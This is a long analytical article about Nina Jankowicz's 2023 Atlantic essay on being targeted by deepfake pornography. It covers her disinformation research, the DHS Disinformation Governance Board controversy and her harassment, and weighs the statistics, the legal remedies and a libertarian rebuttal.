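# Nina Jankowicz on being a target of deepfake pornography: the 2023 Atlantic essay and what followed

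## Before the videos: research on online abuse and the 2022 Homeland Security controversy

Nina Jankowicz is an American researcher and writer on disinformation. In June 2023 she published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Shouldn't Have to Accept Being in Deepfake Porn", after finding sexually explicit fake videos of herself online. By then she had studied the online abuse of women for several years. She had also received a great deal of it herself, mostly after she briefly headed an advisory board at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2022.

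Much of Jankowicz's earlier work concerned Eastern Europe. Her written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Nina Jankowicz* (2025), lists a job managing democracy grants at the National Democratic Institute, a Fulbright fellowship in Ukraine in 2016 and 2017, and four years at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Her first book, *How to Lose the Information War* (2020), examined how European countries responded to Russian disinformation. She now leads the American Sunlight Project, a research and advocacy group.

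### Deepfakes and face-swap tools

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Deepfake pornography is sexually explicit and almost always made without the consent of the person shown. People commonly make it with face-swap software, which puts one person's face onto another person's body in an existing picture or video.

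Early face-swap tools needed many pictures of the victim, because the user had to train a model on that face. Later tools can work from a single ordinary portrait, because their developers have already trained the model on many faces. Anyone with a public career has several such portraits online. The software finds the face in the portrait and converts it into a list of numbers that represents the person's likeness, with as little influence from pose and lighting as possible. Then, in each frame of the video, it locates the performer's face, generates a replacement with the victim's likeness and the performer's angle and expression, and blends the edges into the surrounding skin. The body and movement are real footage of the performer.

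### Writing on the abuse of women

Jankowicz made part of the Atlantic essay's argument two years earlier, in a 2021 Washington Post article titled *The threat from deepfakes isn't hypothetical. Women feel it every day*. Fake Tom Cruise videos on TikTok had prompted warnings that deepfakes would soon cause havoc, and Jankowicz replied that they had long been harming women. Her main example was the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who was targeted in 2018 with a deepfake pornographic video that reached millions of phones. Ayyub went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations, and neither the Indian government nor the social networks acted until United Nations rapporteurs intervened. Jankowicz also cited the researcher Henry Ajder, who had uncovered a Telegram channel whose users paid $1.25 to generate nude images of women. It had more than 680,000 victims.

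Jankowicz also predicted in the article that "the first successful foreign deepfake will likely target an American woman." She cited the precedent of Svitlana Zalishchuk, a Ukrainian member of parliament whom she had interviewed in 2017. Crudely edited sexual photos had damaged Zalishchuk's reputation, and Jankowicz thought a Kremlin operation was almost certainly behind them. Those photos were not deepfakes, so they offer little support for the forecast. Her claim about existing harm was much better supported. Jankowicz counted herself among the women at risk, writing of the threat that one day "we will unwillingly star in deepfake pornography."

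Her research at the time dealt with abuse more broadly. For the Wilson Center's *Malign Creativity* (2021), she led a team that collected online conversations about 13 female politicians across six social media platforms over two months in late 2020. The team found more than 336,000 pieces of abusive content, shared by over 190,000 users. *How the Threat of Abuse Silences Women Online*, an excerpt from Jankowicz's second book, reports that Kamala Harris, then running for vice president, was the target of 78 percent of this content. Some users pasted Harris's face onto pornographic images. Others avoided the platforms' filters by writing "b!tch", posting pictures instead of text, or giving harassment groups innocent names such as "AOC Fan Club".

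The headline total therefore mostly reflects abuse aimed at one candidate during a presidential campaign. The number of women who received abuse, 12 of the 13, better shows how widespread it was. The team tracked no men, so for comparison Jankowicz relied on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studied candidates in the same election. It found that 15 percent of the messages the women in its study received on Twitter were abusive, compared with 5 to 10 percent for their male colleagues.

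That second book, *How to Be a Woman Online*, came out in April 2022 as a practical guide to surviving harassment. In it, Jankowicz argues more broadly that abuse pushes women out of public life. She cites a 2018 survey by the International Women's Media Foundation in which 40 percent of respondents said they had avoided certain stories because of online harassment. She also drew on her own experience. In her 2021 WIRED article, *Online Harassment Toward Women Is Getting Even More Insidious*, she described how strangers called her a traitor and discussed her breasts and the symmetry of her face after she debunked a conspiracy theory in a dry video. In an interview published on 12 April 2022, she told WBUR, a Boston radio station, that she had received hundreds of tweets an hour for two weeks, and that this was "not even that bad" compared with what others get. DHS announced her new job fifteen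 days after the interview was published.

### The Disinformation Governance Board

Several DHS agencies were already countering false claims that affected their work, such as rumours during natural disasters or smugglers' lies to migrants, but they had no common rules for doing so. In September 2021 two senior officials, Robert Silvers and Samantha Vinograd, sent Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas a memo with three options: leave the agencies to themselves, set up a board to write shared safeguards, or appoint a central coordinator. Silvers's office recommended the board, and Mayorkas agreed. The memo and the board's charter are public because two Republican senators, Grassley and Hawley (2022), obtained them from whistleblowers and released them with a letter to Mayorkas.

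The two documents differ on the board's role, which matters for the later argument. The September plan gave the board no part in coordinating operations and left the agencies to handle their own dealings with technology companies. The charter of February 2022 still left operations to the agencies, but it told the board to coordinate their efforts and to act as the department's "internal and external point of contact" with the private sector on misleading information. The board's members, senior officials from across the department, would make the decisions. The executive director would propose agenda items, supervise a small staff, carry out those decisions through a steering group and represent that group to outsiders.

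Jankowicz became executive director of the DHS Disinformation Governance Board on 2 March 2022. The public heard of the board on 27 April, when DHS issued a statement about Russian disinformation and human smugglers. The Associated Press reported the statement in *DHS 'Disinformation Governance Board' to tackle Russia, migrant smugglers* (2022). Mayorkas spoke about the board at a House hearing the same day without making its purpose clear, according to PolitiFact, and DHS took nearly a week to publish a fact sheet. Seitz and Merchant, also of the Associated Press, wrote in early May that the lack of credible information had made the board "an instant target for criticism."

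DHS paused the board on 18 May, and Jankowicz resigned that day. In August an outside advisory council told the department that it did not need a separate board, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board*. Mayorkas dissolved the board and rescinded its charter on 24 August, according to CNN (2022). The Record noted in *One woman's Orwellian experience with disinformation* that the board had never met.

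Jankowicz held the post for eleven weeks, from 2 March until her resignation on 18 May. The public knew about it for the last three, after the announcement on 27 April. Accounts of her tenure give both figures, and some reports confuse the two by dating her appointment to the announcement.

### The dispute over the board

Within hours of the announcement, the right-wing commentator Jack Posobiec called the board a "ministry of truth", after the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Jankowicz told Benson of the newsletter Public Notice that she was the top story on Fox News by the next day. Republican politicians took up the phrase. Turner and Katko (2022), the senior Republicans on the House intelligence and homeland security committees, called the board "a political tool to be wielded by the party in control." Twenty state attorneys general demanded that it be abolished.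 Seitz and Merchant found that some civil liberties advocates were also worried about the board.

Grassley and Hawley made the most detailed case against the board's purpose. Its remit extended beyond falsehoods to "malinformation", a term that DHS's own cybersecurity agency applies to material "based on fact" but used misleadingly. The September memo listed claims about the effectiveness of masks as an example of disinformation, at a time when Americans were arguing about masks every day. The senators also released draft notes for a meeting between Silvers and two Twitter executives, which proposed that Twitter join information exchanges on domestic extremism and irregular migration. From this they concluded that DHS might want platforms to suppress opinions on its behalf.

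Other critics objected to Jankowicz herself. In October 2020, the New York Post published material from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate. Jankowicz told the Associated Press to view it as "a Trump campaign product" and described the account of how it surfaced as a fairy tale. News organisations later verified material from the laptop. *Nina Jankowicz's Faulty Record, Not Her Critics, Doomed the Disinformation Board*, published in Reason, argued that this had been the critical test of a disinformation expert and that she had failed it. Grassley and Hawley also cited her 2016 tweets about a supposed secret server linking Donald Trump to a Russian bank, a story they described as debunked.

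Jankowicz has answered both lines of attack many times. In *You're Wrong About Nina Jankowicz*, Jankowicz (2026) grants that the board's name was awful and its launch badly handled, but maintains that it advised DHS on the department's own communications. For example, if a rumour spread that the border was open, DHS would say that it was closed. She writes that she had neither the power nor the wish to censor anyone, and that the people who claimed otherwise were lying. She defended her record to WBUR in *What happened to Nina Jankowicz when Fox News came for her*, saying that critics had taken her statements out of context, that she never called the laptop fake, and that the Twitter meeting never took place.

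The documents support her on the central charge, since nothing in the charter let the board remove a post or order a company to do so. But her description omits that dealing with private companies was part of the board's job, and a government department that tells a platform which posts are false may pressure it without giving an order. Her defence of the laptop remarks is weaker. One of them was a live comment on a presidential debate, but mkhammer points out in *Scrutinizing the Disinformation Board and Jankowicz Wasn't Disinformation and Still Isn't* that she said much the same to the Associated Press as an expert.

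Jankowicz sued Fox for defamation in 2023 and lost twice. A federal judge dismissed the case in July 2024, and the ruling, *Jankowicz v. Fox News Network, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware), largely agreed with the critics. The judge read the board's charter as describing a body "formed precisely to police information", whose aim one could fairly call a form of censorship. The appeals court ruled against her in September 2025 on narrower grounds, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nina Jankowicz, Former "Disinformation Governance Board" Director, Loses Libel Suit Against Fox* (2025) excerpts. It held that most of the statements were about the board rather than her, or were opinion, and that "censorship" was too vague to prove true or false. It also found the claim that DHS had fired her substantially true, since the board's pause abolished her position and left her only the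 offer of a lesser one. Neither court held a trial, and the appeals court did not decide whether the board would have censored anybody.

### The harassment of 2022

Nearly all the figures for the campaign against Jankowicz come from Jankowicz herself. By her count, reported by WBUR, Fox featured her in more than 250 segments and made false statements about her more than 400 times. The second number depends on her judgement of what was false, and the courts did not share that judgement. Jankowicz also says that an outside group, Advance Democracy, found that 70 percent of Fox's segments in the week after the announcement mentioned her or the board.

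There is no independent count of the threats Jankowicz received. She told WBUR there were hundreds. The Washington Times (2024) quotes her telling Congress, in an April 2023 deposition, of "tens of thousands of death threats". The lower figure is safer to repeat. One sender told her to quit "before we destroy your life", and a man wrote that she should hang for treason. People published her home address. A security consultant she hired told her not to buy petrol alone or go out for coffee, and then to leave her house. She wore a hat, sunglasses and a mask in public.

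Much of the abuse concerned her sex. Fox guests and hosts called her a "chick" and, she recalls, a "bimbo", and online commenters discussed her body, as they had in the episode she described for WIRED. She told WBUR that Russian state television rebroadcast the Fox segments in translation. That was close to what she had warned of in 2021, a foreign state exploiting the abuse of an American woman, though without a deepfake.

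mkhammer, who condemns the threats, objects that Jankowicz and sympathetic reporters treat criticism and harassment as one thing. The distinction is fair, and most of what Turner, Katko and the two senators said was ordinary political criticism. Jankowicz's reply concerns particular claims. The Fox host Tucker Carlson had told viewers that she would have men with guns to enforce her opinions, and she believes this inspired many of the threats. The timing fits, but nobody has traced the senders' motives.

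DHS did little to help. According to The Washington Times, she testified that Mayorkas's communications advisers vetoed her plan to brief Congress, and she told WBUR that the department had in effect barred her from defending herself. The abuse continued after she resigned. In May 2023, a year later, she reported another attempt to publish her personal details, made on the morning of her WBUR interview. She had also become wary of sharing other women's work on Twitter because the people who followed her there to attack her would then attack those women too.

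## The 2023 discovery and the harms the essay describes

One morning in June 2023, about a year after she left DHS, Jankowicz woke to a Google Alert, an automatic email she used to follow news about herself. It led to a deepfake pornography website that had tagged her name and image. She described the discovery and spoke of "a couple of videos" in PBS News Hour's *Women face new sexual harassment with deepfake pornography* (2023), an interview broadcast on 27 June, two days after the date of the Atlantic essay. The law professor Spencer Overton told a House subcommittee that there were at least three (*Testimony of Spencer Overton*, 2023).

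Jankowicz did not name a maker or a tool in the interview. Thomas Knapp, a critic, wrote in The Garrison Center's *Deepfake Porn is Creepy, Disgusting … and Speech/Expression* that the source picture was her official US government portrait, which is in the public domain. In the passage he quotes from her essay, Jankowicz writes only that makers use "a publicly available photo".

His account is technically plausible, since one portrait is now enough to make a deepfake. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, points out that officeholders cannot keep such portraits private, because governments and parliaments publish them as a routine condition of the job.

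Overton also cites a June 2023 report by the Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, on another deepfake of Jankowicz. In that video, a fake Jankowicz called Jews a "scourge of evil".

### Humiliation and lost privacy

In a passage of the essay that Overton quotes, Jankowicz grants that such videos offer viewers "cheap thrills" but argues that their deeper purpose is to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women". She added on PBS that the videos placed her in what would be an extremely private moment. She had lost control over whether strangers could watch her, or a convincing likeness of her, having sex, even though the body was someone else's and the videos revealed no private fact about her.

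Jankowicz writes that she is "somewhat inured" to such abuse after years of studying it, but warns that a video could end the career, or even threaten the life, of a woman in a more conservative or patriarchal setting. Rana Ayyub, the Indian journalist whose case Jankowicz had written about in 2021, fits that warning better than Jankowicz does. Overton reports that Ayyub stopped writing after the attack and has since been unable to publish in India's news outlets.

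Jankowicz said on PBS that the deepfake videos were "not even in the top 10 worst things" to have happened to her in the past year or so. Other accounts describe what else she had faced. Politico's *A surreal experience* (Przybyla, 2023) reported in March 2023 that a man had stalked her for nearly a year, recorded her without her consent and said in a video that her newborn belonged in "baby jail". She had obtained a restraining order against him that February. Jankowicz told The Record that she and her husband had slept with chairs wedged under the door, and that strangers had sent her empty egg cartons, a taunt about her age and fertility.

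A video on a specialist website was a smaller danger than a man who followed her in person. She had also expected such a video, and told PBS she was surprised that finding it had taken so long. Her remark therefore shows how bad the rest of the harassment was. Her own case is also limited as evidence, because she traced no lost job or particular threat to the videos.

### Pressure to withdraw

Jankowicz told PBS News Hour that online harassment aims to exhaust a woman until she no longer wants to speak out. She responded to the videos by writing about them in a national magazine, but Overton gathered evidence that other women do fall silent. In a 2016 American survey, 41 percent of women aged 15 to 29 said they censored themselves to avoid online harassment, compared with 33 percent of men that age. In a later study of 14,000 girls in 31 countries, 19 percent of those who often faced harassment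 said they used social media less, and 12 percent had stopped using it. A 2019 study found that politically active women sent fewer tweets after online attacks.

All three concern harassment in general, so they cannot show how much deepfakes add to it, but they support the broader claim that abuse drives some women offline.

The essay's claim about purpose is harder to support. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) found in *The State of Deepfakes* that 99 percent of the people in the pornographic deepfakes they analysed were actresses and musicians. South Korean pop singers alone made up a quarter. Most of these women were presumably chosen for their fame and looks, not to punish them for what they had said about politics. Jankowicz partly allowed for this on PBS, where she said that men had built the tools to demean women or for their own sexual pleasure. Someone who makes a deepfake only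 for sexual pleasure can still frighten a woman into silence, so the harm Jankowicz describes can occur even if she is wrong about the motive.

### Time and money

By March 2023, according to Przybyla, Jankowicz was caring for a new baby while working with four sets of advisers, who handled the restraining order, a subpoena from the Republican congressman Jim Jordan, a lawsuit accusing her of censoring someone, and the tax on money she was raising online for her legal fees. She expected to need another lawyer to sue Fox. She had also paid for the security consultant. On PBS she said that the stalker and the lawsuits had taken time from the work she wanted to do on disinformation and national security.

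All these expenses began before she knew about the videos. They came from being the target of a national harassment campaign, and the videos can only have added to the later expenses. The campaign continued after the essay. In *Today we see the biggest restriction on freedom of expression* (2025), an interview with the Hungarian news site Lakmusz, Jankowicz said that she was still receiving threats and that a cyberstalker was still harassing her and her family.

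### Women in politics

The essay's largest claim is that these videos damage democracy, because they reduce women in public life to sex objects whatever they have achieved. Jankowicz listed as targets the Democrats Kamala Harris, Nancy Pelosi and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and the Republicans Nikki Haley and Elise Stefanik, the last of whom had repeatedly attacked the Disinformation Governance Board.

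Sexual images of women politicians were common before deepfakes existed. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* cites a 2016 survey of 55 women parliamentarians from 39 countries, 42 percent of whom had come across extremely humiliating or sexually charged images of themselves on social media. Some of the images were doctored to show them naked. The sample is small, and the survey predates the first deepfakes by a year.

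Shultz's September 2026 audit, a much larger and more recent count, covered 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union. It linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, or one woman in 14 and one man in 500. These totals include both members depicted in such material and members he found "associated with" it. Shultz also describes "gateway" pages, which show a politician's biography and ordinary photographs beside a link to a nudify app, software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. He is the lead researcher at the American Sunlight Project, which Jankowicz runs, so his audit is not an independent check on her argument. However, the gap between women and men is so large that it would remain even if the count contained considerable error.

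The essay also implies that women will leave politics or never enter it. Overton quotes the law professor Danielle Citron on a survey in which 80 percent of Australian women said that the online mistreatment of female politicians made them less likely to go into politics. People do not always act on such answers, and the question covered every kind of online abuse. Jankowicz told Lakmusz that fewer women and minorities would enter public service, but she was talking about the failure of her lawsuit against Fox. On PBS, she widened her 2021 forecast about foreign deepfakes, saying that Russia, China and Iran would use such videos against women in the US government.

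### Why a labelled fake can still do harm

The videos of Jankowicz appeared on a website devoted to deepfakes, so visitors knew, or could easily have known, that she had never taken part. Jankowicz raised this point on PBS and said the aim was still to humiliate her.

Her point separates pornographic deepfakes from most other disinformation. A fake clip of a president announcing a surrender works only if somebody believes it. Drawing on a growing body of research, Mahr (2026) argues in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* that the main harm of deepfake pornography comes from making and circulating a sexual image of someone who did not agree to it, rather than from deceiving viewers. A viewer who knows the video is fake still watches a recognisable woman in a sex scene, and she has to live with knowing that colleagues and strangers can watch it too.

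Knapp, of The Garrison Center, objects that Jankowicz "isn't in the porn" because only a photograph of her is, and he compares the result to a novel with characters based on real people. He is right that the body is not hers, but the maker added her face, and the site added her name, so that people would watch the clip as a video of her.

A label also protects the victim only while the video stays where it was labeled. Shultz's *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, an article for the European Digital Media Observatory, notes that people can copy and repost a fake, and search engines can index it, faster than anyone can track it down. The fake video of Ayyub spread through group messages and social media, with no website to explain what it was.

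Search engines extend the damage by attaching the material to the victim's name. Jankowicz learned of her videos this way. Shultz found in his audit that 47 records from a large deepfake site still appeared in Google results more than a month after the site was seized. An employer or relative who looks up a woman's name may see such a result without opening the page that marks it as fake.

Noelle Martin, an Australian whom Fortune (2023) interviewed, found pornographic fakes of herself when she searched for her own image out of curiosity. Ten years later she still did not know who had made them. Fortune calls the images deepfakes, but they date from about 2013, four years before the word existed. They were probably made with ordinary photo editing, which can evidently do lasting harm too.

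### What Jankowicz found on the sites

For the essay, Jankowicz searched a well-known deepfake site for members of the Trump family. According to her PBS interviewer's summary, she found one video of Donald Trump and pages of sexually explicit videos of his wife Melania and daughter Ivanka. This was one search of one site, but Trump was far more famous than either woman and had far more political enemies, so neither fame nor hostility can explain the difference.

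Jankowicz also read forums used by people who make deepfake pornography. She told PBS News Hour that the men there worried about being identified but showed no such concern for the women in their videos. They considered it fair to use anyone whose image was public in what they called art. In the essay, she wrote that they also excused the videos as parody.

### The 96 percent figure

PBS introduced Jankowicz by saying that, according to a 2019 study, 96 percent of all deepfake videos were nonconsensual pornography. The study, *The State of Deepfakes*, came from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold tools for detecting deepfakes. In June and July 2019, Ajder and colleagues found 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 13,254 were on websites dedicated to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, for a total of 14,056, or 95.8 percent.

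The researchers counted pornographic and non-pornographic deepfakes differently. They found whole websites of pornographic deepfakes through Google and forum links, and searched the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites for the word "deepfake". On YouTube, a search for that word mostly brought up videos about deepfakes, so they counted only channels that mainly published deepfakes. They therefore missed deepfakes on other channels, as well as private videos and most fakes that nobody had labelled. The 96 percent is a share of the videos they could find, and is probably somewhat too high. But even if they had overlooked nine out of ten non-pornographic deepfakes and no pornographic ones, pornography would still have been the majority, at about 69 percent.

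The figure does not measure the sex of the people shown, though on PBS Jankowicz applied it to women, citing "that 96 percent figure of nonconsensual pornographic videos of women". Deeptrace measured sex separately and found that every subject on five pornographic sites was a woman. Joseph Cox of Vice reports that the sample was 7,144 videos. To identify the subjects, the team took names from the pages and video titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database of notable people where private individuals would rarely appear. The finding therefore covers only celebrities the method could recognise, and the study does not show how often makers target ordinary women or men.

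A second set of numbers has since largely replaced the first. Overton cites a 2023 report in which the website Home Security Heroes stated that 98 percent of deepfake videos were pornography and that 99 percent of the people in that pornography were women. It also counted 21,019 new pornographic deepfake videos in 2023, up from 3,725 the year before. Kristof (2024) repeated both percentages in the New York Times article *The Deepfake Porn of Kids and Celebrities That Gets Millions of Views*, and Shultz was still using them in 2026.

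Three versions of the statistic appeared at the November 2023 House hearing where Overton testified. In the transcript by Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, Congressman Gerald Connolly cited 96 percent of videos, while Overton's written testimony gave 98 percent. The chair, Nancy Mace, said that more than 90 percent of deepfake *images* were pornographic. Neither study's headline figure covers still images, which are far more numerous than videos. Miller quotes the analyst Genevieve Oh, who counted over 415,000 pornographic deepfake images uploaded to the ten leading sites that year.

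The safest conclusion is that most of the deepfake videos researchers could find in 2019 and 2023 were pornographic, and that nearly all the identifiable people in the pornographic ones were women. Neither percentage measures the situation in 2026.

### Whether the tools work on men

Jankowicz gave PBS a technical reason for the imbalance. She said the models are "trained on women's bodies", so a face-swap tool will not work as well on a picture of a man.

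Good evidence supports her claim in the case of nudify apps. The best-known early example, DeepNude, went on sale in June 2019 and took 30 seconds to produce a fake nude. Ajder and colleagues report that it could not work on photographs of men because its makers had trained it specifically on images of women. They withdrew it within days, after press coverage brought more visitors than their servers could handle, but others kept repackaging and selling the software. Shultz writes that many current nudify apps still do not work on men. These apps have to generate the body under the clothes, and they can generate only the kinds of bodies that appear in their training images.

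Face-swap software doesn't need this, since it replaces the face and leaves the performer's body unchanged. Deeptrace's own figures are also evidence against Jankowicz's claim. Men made up 61 percent of the subjects in its sample of non-pornographic YouTube deepfakes, which Cox puts at fewer than 500 videos. The fake Tom Cruise videos that Jankowicz discussed in 2021 were convincing enough to alarm the press.

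Her account of why people built the software is better supported. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who opened a forum in November 2017 for putting female celebrities' faces into pornography. That user's code became the basis of later open-source tools, which could also swap men's faces. Jankowicz found one video of Donald Trump but pages of videos of his wife and daughter, which probably reflects what the makers and their audience wanted to see.

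## What the essay asked for, and the free-speech objection

### The law in mid-2023

Jankowicz already had lawyers when she found the videos, but American law gave them little they could use. No federal statute dealt directly with deepfake pornography of adults. Nearly every state had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, but legislators had written most of these laws for real photographs and videos. WORLD's *Fake pornography, real victims* cites a 2023 count by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an advocacy group, which found that 48 states had such a law and only four had one specifically about deepfake pornography. By March 2024, ten states had made it a crime to create or share deepfakes, according to The Markup's *With AI, Anyone Can Be a Victim of Nonconsensual Porn* (2024). Coverage still varied greatly from state to state when Rosen (2025) reviewed it in *Deepfakes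 and Intimate Partner Violence*.

In *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, George (2024) traces the gap to the wording of the older laws, which refer to a "person whose intimate parts" appear in an image or who is "engaged in sexual conduct". In a face-swap video, the intimate parts belong to the performer, and the victim did not engage in the sexual conduct. In 2022 Congress gave people a federal right to sue over the disclosure of their intimate images, but that law was also meant for real images.

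Five days before the essay appeared, the law professor Matthew Kugler told Bloomberg Law, in *Deepfake Porn, Political Ads Push States to Curb Rampant AI Use* (2023), that an "honestly presented" pornographic deepfake did not necessarily break any existing law. The openly labelled videos of Jankowicz probably fitted that description.

Many state laws also required proof of motive. MercatorNet's *Deepfake porn* cites Susanna Gibson, a former political candidate who founded a group to fight such abuse. She said that most laws on intimate images required the victim to show that the perpetrator meant to harass or intimidate her. A man could deny that intent by saying he was making art, as the men on the forums Jankowicz read did.

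### Why most cases fail

Jankowicz told PBS News Hour that state laws help only "if you can find out who they are." A woman who wants to sue needs a defendant, and usually all she has is an account name. She can ask a court to order the website to hand over its records, but a site run from abroad may ignore the order, and even if it complies, the records may not identify anyone. George reports that the largest deepfake pornography site urges its users to stay anonymous. To upload videos there, a user supplies links to his datasets, a username and an email address that need not be real. Even if the site recorded his internet address, he may have disguised it with a VPN, which routes traffic through another computer.

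If she learns his name, she still needs a court with power over him. Jankowicz said that a victim might succeed against someone in her own state but had no real recourse against anyone outside it. Her claim is too strong for defendants elsewhere in the United States, because American courts can sometimes hear claims against people in other states. It is closer to the truth for defendants abroad, because a victim who wins must still get a foreign court to enforce the judgment. One woman in the United States told George that she knew who had targeted her but took no legal action because he lived in Canada.

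Suing the website instead rarely works, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. The police may be no more useful. *Deeply Dehumanizing, Degrading, and Violating* (Pascale, 2023) opens with a hypothetical victim whom the police cannot help, based on the experience of Noelle Martin, the Australian who had found fakes of herself a decade earlier.

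That leaves copyright, which Section 230 does not affect. A website that ignores a valid copyright notice can become liable, so some victims use copyright to get videos removed. Jankowicz tried this, but in The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, she says that even after a copyright claim against the original poster, "as in my case", the videos "proliferate around the internet". A notice covers only the copies it lists, and someone else can upload the video again the next day.

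Copyright is also poorly suited to these cases because it normally belongs to whoever took the photograph or filmed the scene, not to the person shown. If Knapp is right that the source picture was Jankowicz's official portrait, nobody owned the copyright in it. Jankowicz did not say which work her claim covered.

### The requests to lawmakers

In the essay, Jankowicz supported legislation that would give victims "somewhat easier recourse". This was most likely the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, H.R. 3106, which Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, had introduced in May 2023. ITIF's *Blame Lawmakers, Not AI, for Failing to Prevent Fake Explicit Images* (2024) describes it as an update to the Violence Against Women Act. Under the bill, anyone who disclosed or threatened to disclose a digitally created or altered intimate image without consent could have faced both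 a lawsuit and criminal charges.

The bill would have closed the gap that George identifies, so a victim's rights would no longer have depended on which state she lived in. But "somewhat easier" was a fair description, because she would still have had to find out whom to sue. In Scientific American's *Tougher AI Policies Could Protect Taylor Swift—And Everyone Else—From Deepfakes* (2024), Amir Ghavi, a lawyer who specialises in AI, says of federal bans in general that the people responsible are unlikely to identify themselves and that forensic tests cannot always establish which software made an image. The bill also targeted disclosure, so it would not have covered someone who made a video and kept it to himself.

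According to her PBS interviewer, Jankowicz also begged policymakers to stop the men who use AI to discredit and humiliate women before addressing the greater, existential threats that AI might pose. On air, she asked stalling legislators to imagine their wife, daughter, sister or mother in a deepfake pornographic video. She called this appeal "a little bit trite" because women should not need it to have their privacy respected.

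Jankowicz asked little of technology companies. PBS and Knapp report only demands on lawmakers from the essay, and in the interview she did not call on websites, search engines or social networks to act. The omission matters because a platform can remove a video without knowing who made it. Caryn Marjorie, a social media influencer, told Scientific American that she had repeatedly reported an account posting deepfakes of her in early 2024 and that it stayed online. A former policymaker told the magazine that platforms already limit the spread of copyrighted films and music and could do the same with deepfakes. Jankowicz may still have been right to start with Congress. Michael Karanicolas, who runs a technology law institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in the same article that companies seldom respond to anything except coercive regulation.

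### Present harm and future AI

The essay appeared a month after more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", Rolling Stone India reported. Jankowicz told PBS that she wanted legislators to look at the threat "facing us today" and not to "wax poetic" about threats that might come later.

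There is good evidence that lawmakers had neglected pornographic deepfakes. A law review note, *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, observes that much of the existing law on AI-generated content concerns elections. George adds that most research and government money goes to deepfakes as a political or security threat. This evidence shows that fake political videos had drawn attention away from pornographic ones, as Jankowicz complained in 2021, but not that worry about extinction held up Morelle's bill.

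The causes of banning sexual deepfakes and preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI compete mainly for legislators' time and public attention. A ban on sharing sexual deepfakes needed an amendment to an existing statute. Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe would take other measures, such as testing the most powerful models, and mostly other experts. Congress could work on both. A harm is not larger than another just because it has already begun, and a legislator could reasonably worry more about a small chance of human extinction than about any harm now under way.

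Jankowicz's argument is stronger as a claim that legislation on sexual deepfakes was ready for a vote. Morelle had drafted a narrow bill for a known group of victims, and Congress could vote on it without first settling the rest of AI policy. On PBS she criticised lawmakers who planned to deal with sexual deepfakes as part of "the broader A.I. threat", which would have made victims wait for a law that was much harder to pass.

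### Knapp's reply

The essay drew few direct responses. Jankowicz discussed the deepfakes on PBS and on *Techtonic*, a podcast from ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression. Overton quoted the essay in his testimony to Congress that November. The only published rebuttal appears to be Thomas Knapp's column for The Garrison Center, a libertarian outlet that he directs.

Knapp accepts that Jankowicz has good reason to be upset and calls the makers "sick puppies", but he regards a deepfake as fiction that deserves the same protection as any other. He argues that she sat willingly for the portrait and that it now belongs to the public to use as it likes. He also rejects the term "nonconsensual porn", which he says properly describes abducting people and forcing them to perform sexual acts on camera. He believes the law should punish only what violates rights, so unless the makers resort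 to coercion or violence, other people may only try to persuade them to stop.

Knapp's precedent is *Primary Colors*, Joe Klein's 1996 novel about a presidential candidate who is recognisably Bill Clinton. Daria Carter-Clark, a librarian, believed she was the model for a character who has a sexual fling with the candidate. She sued for libel and lost. Knapp concludes that deepfakes deserve the same protection as novels about real people.

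The point about the portrait confuses copyright with the rights of the person pictured. Anyone may copy a public-domain photograph without infringing copyright, but that does not settle whether they may use the face in it to defame her or invade her privacy. The video also uses material besides the portrait. 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind* points out that every deepfake involves at least two people, the one whose face the maker uses and the one whose body he uses. The second is almost always a porn performer. George cites the law professor Rebecca Delfino, who argues that such performers may have agreed to the original video but probably never agreed to have someone else's face put on their bodies.

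Knapp's rule about coercion would also eliminate many laws besides a ban on deepfakes. A man who posts a real sex video of his former girlfriend uses no violence, and neither does a newspaper that prints a ruinous lie. A consistent libertarian might accept that both should go unpunished, but that is not American law, and most states had already rejected the idea when they banned sharing real intimate images without consent.

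The novel is also a poor comparison. To win a libel case, a plaintiff must show that people would reasonably take the statement to be about her. A woman whose own face and name are attached to a video can show this far more easily than someone who sees herself in an invented character with another name.

### Can a labelled fake be defamatory?

*Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* takes its definition of defamation from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. The plaintiff must prove four things:

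1. The defendant made a false statement about her that would damage her reputation.
2. He communicated it to at least one other person.
3. He was at least negligent about whether it was false.
4. The statement is of a kind that the law treats as harmful in itself, or it caused her a financial loss.

An unlabelled pornographic deepfake can meet all four. Courts accept that a picture can make a false statement, and in 2004 Iowa's highest court upheld a finding of libel over a photograph altered to show a woman exposing her breasts. Public figures often have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, but the maker of a deepfake knows it is fake. Many courts also presume harm from false claims about a person's sexual conduct.

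Labelling a deepfake as fake usually defeats the victim's case at the first step. In *Byrd v. Hustler Magazine* (1983), a man sued over a doctored photograph in which he appeared to make an obscene gesture. The Florida court agreed that the picture alone would have given the impression that he had posed for it, but he lost because a caption indicated that it had been doctored. Kugler and his co-author Carly Pace likewise conclude that such a label would generally prevent liability. But someone who takes an admitted fake from a deepfake site and posts it elsewhere without explanation is making a false statement, and the victim may be able to sue him.

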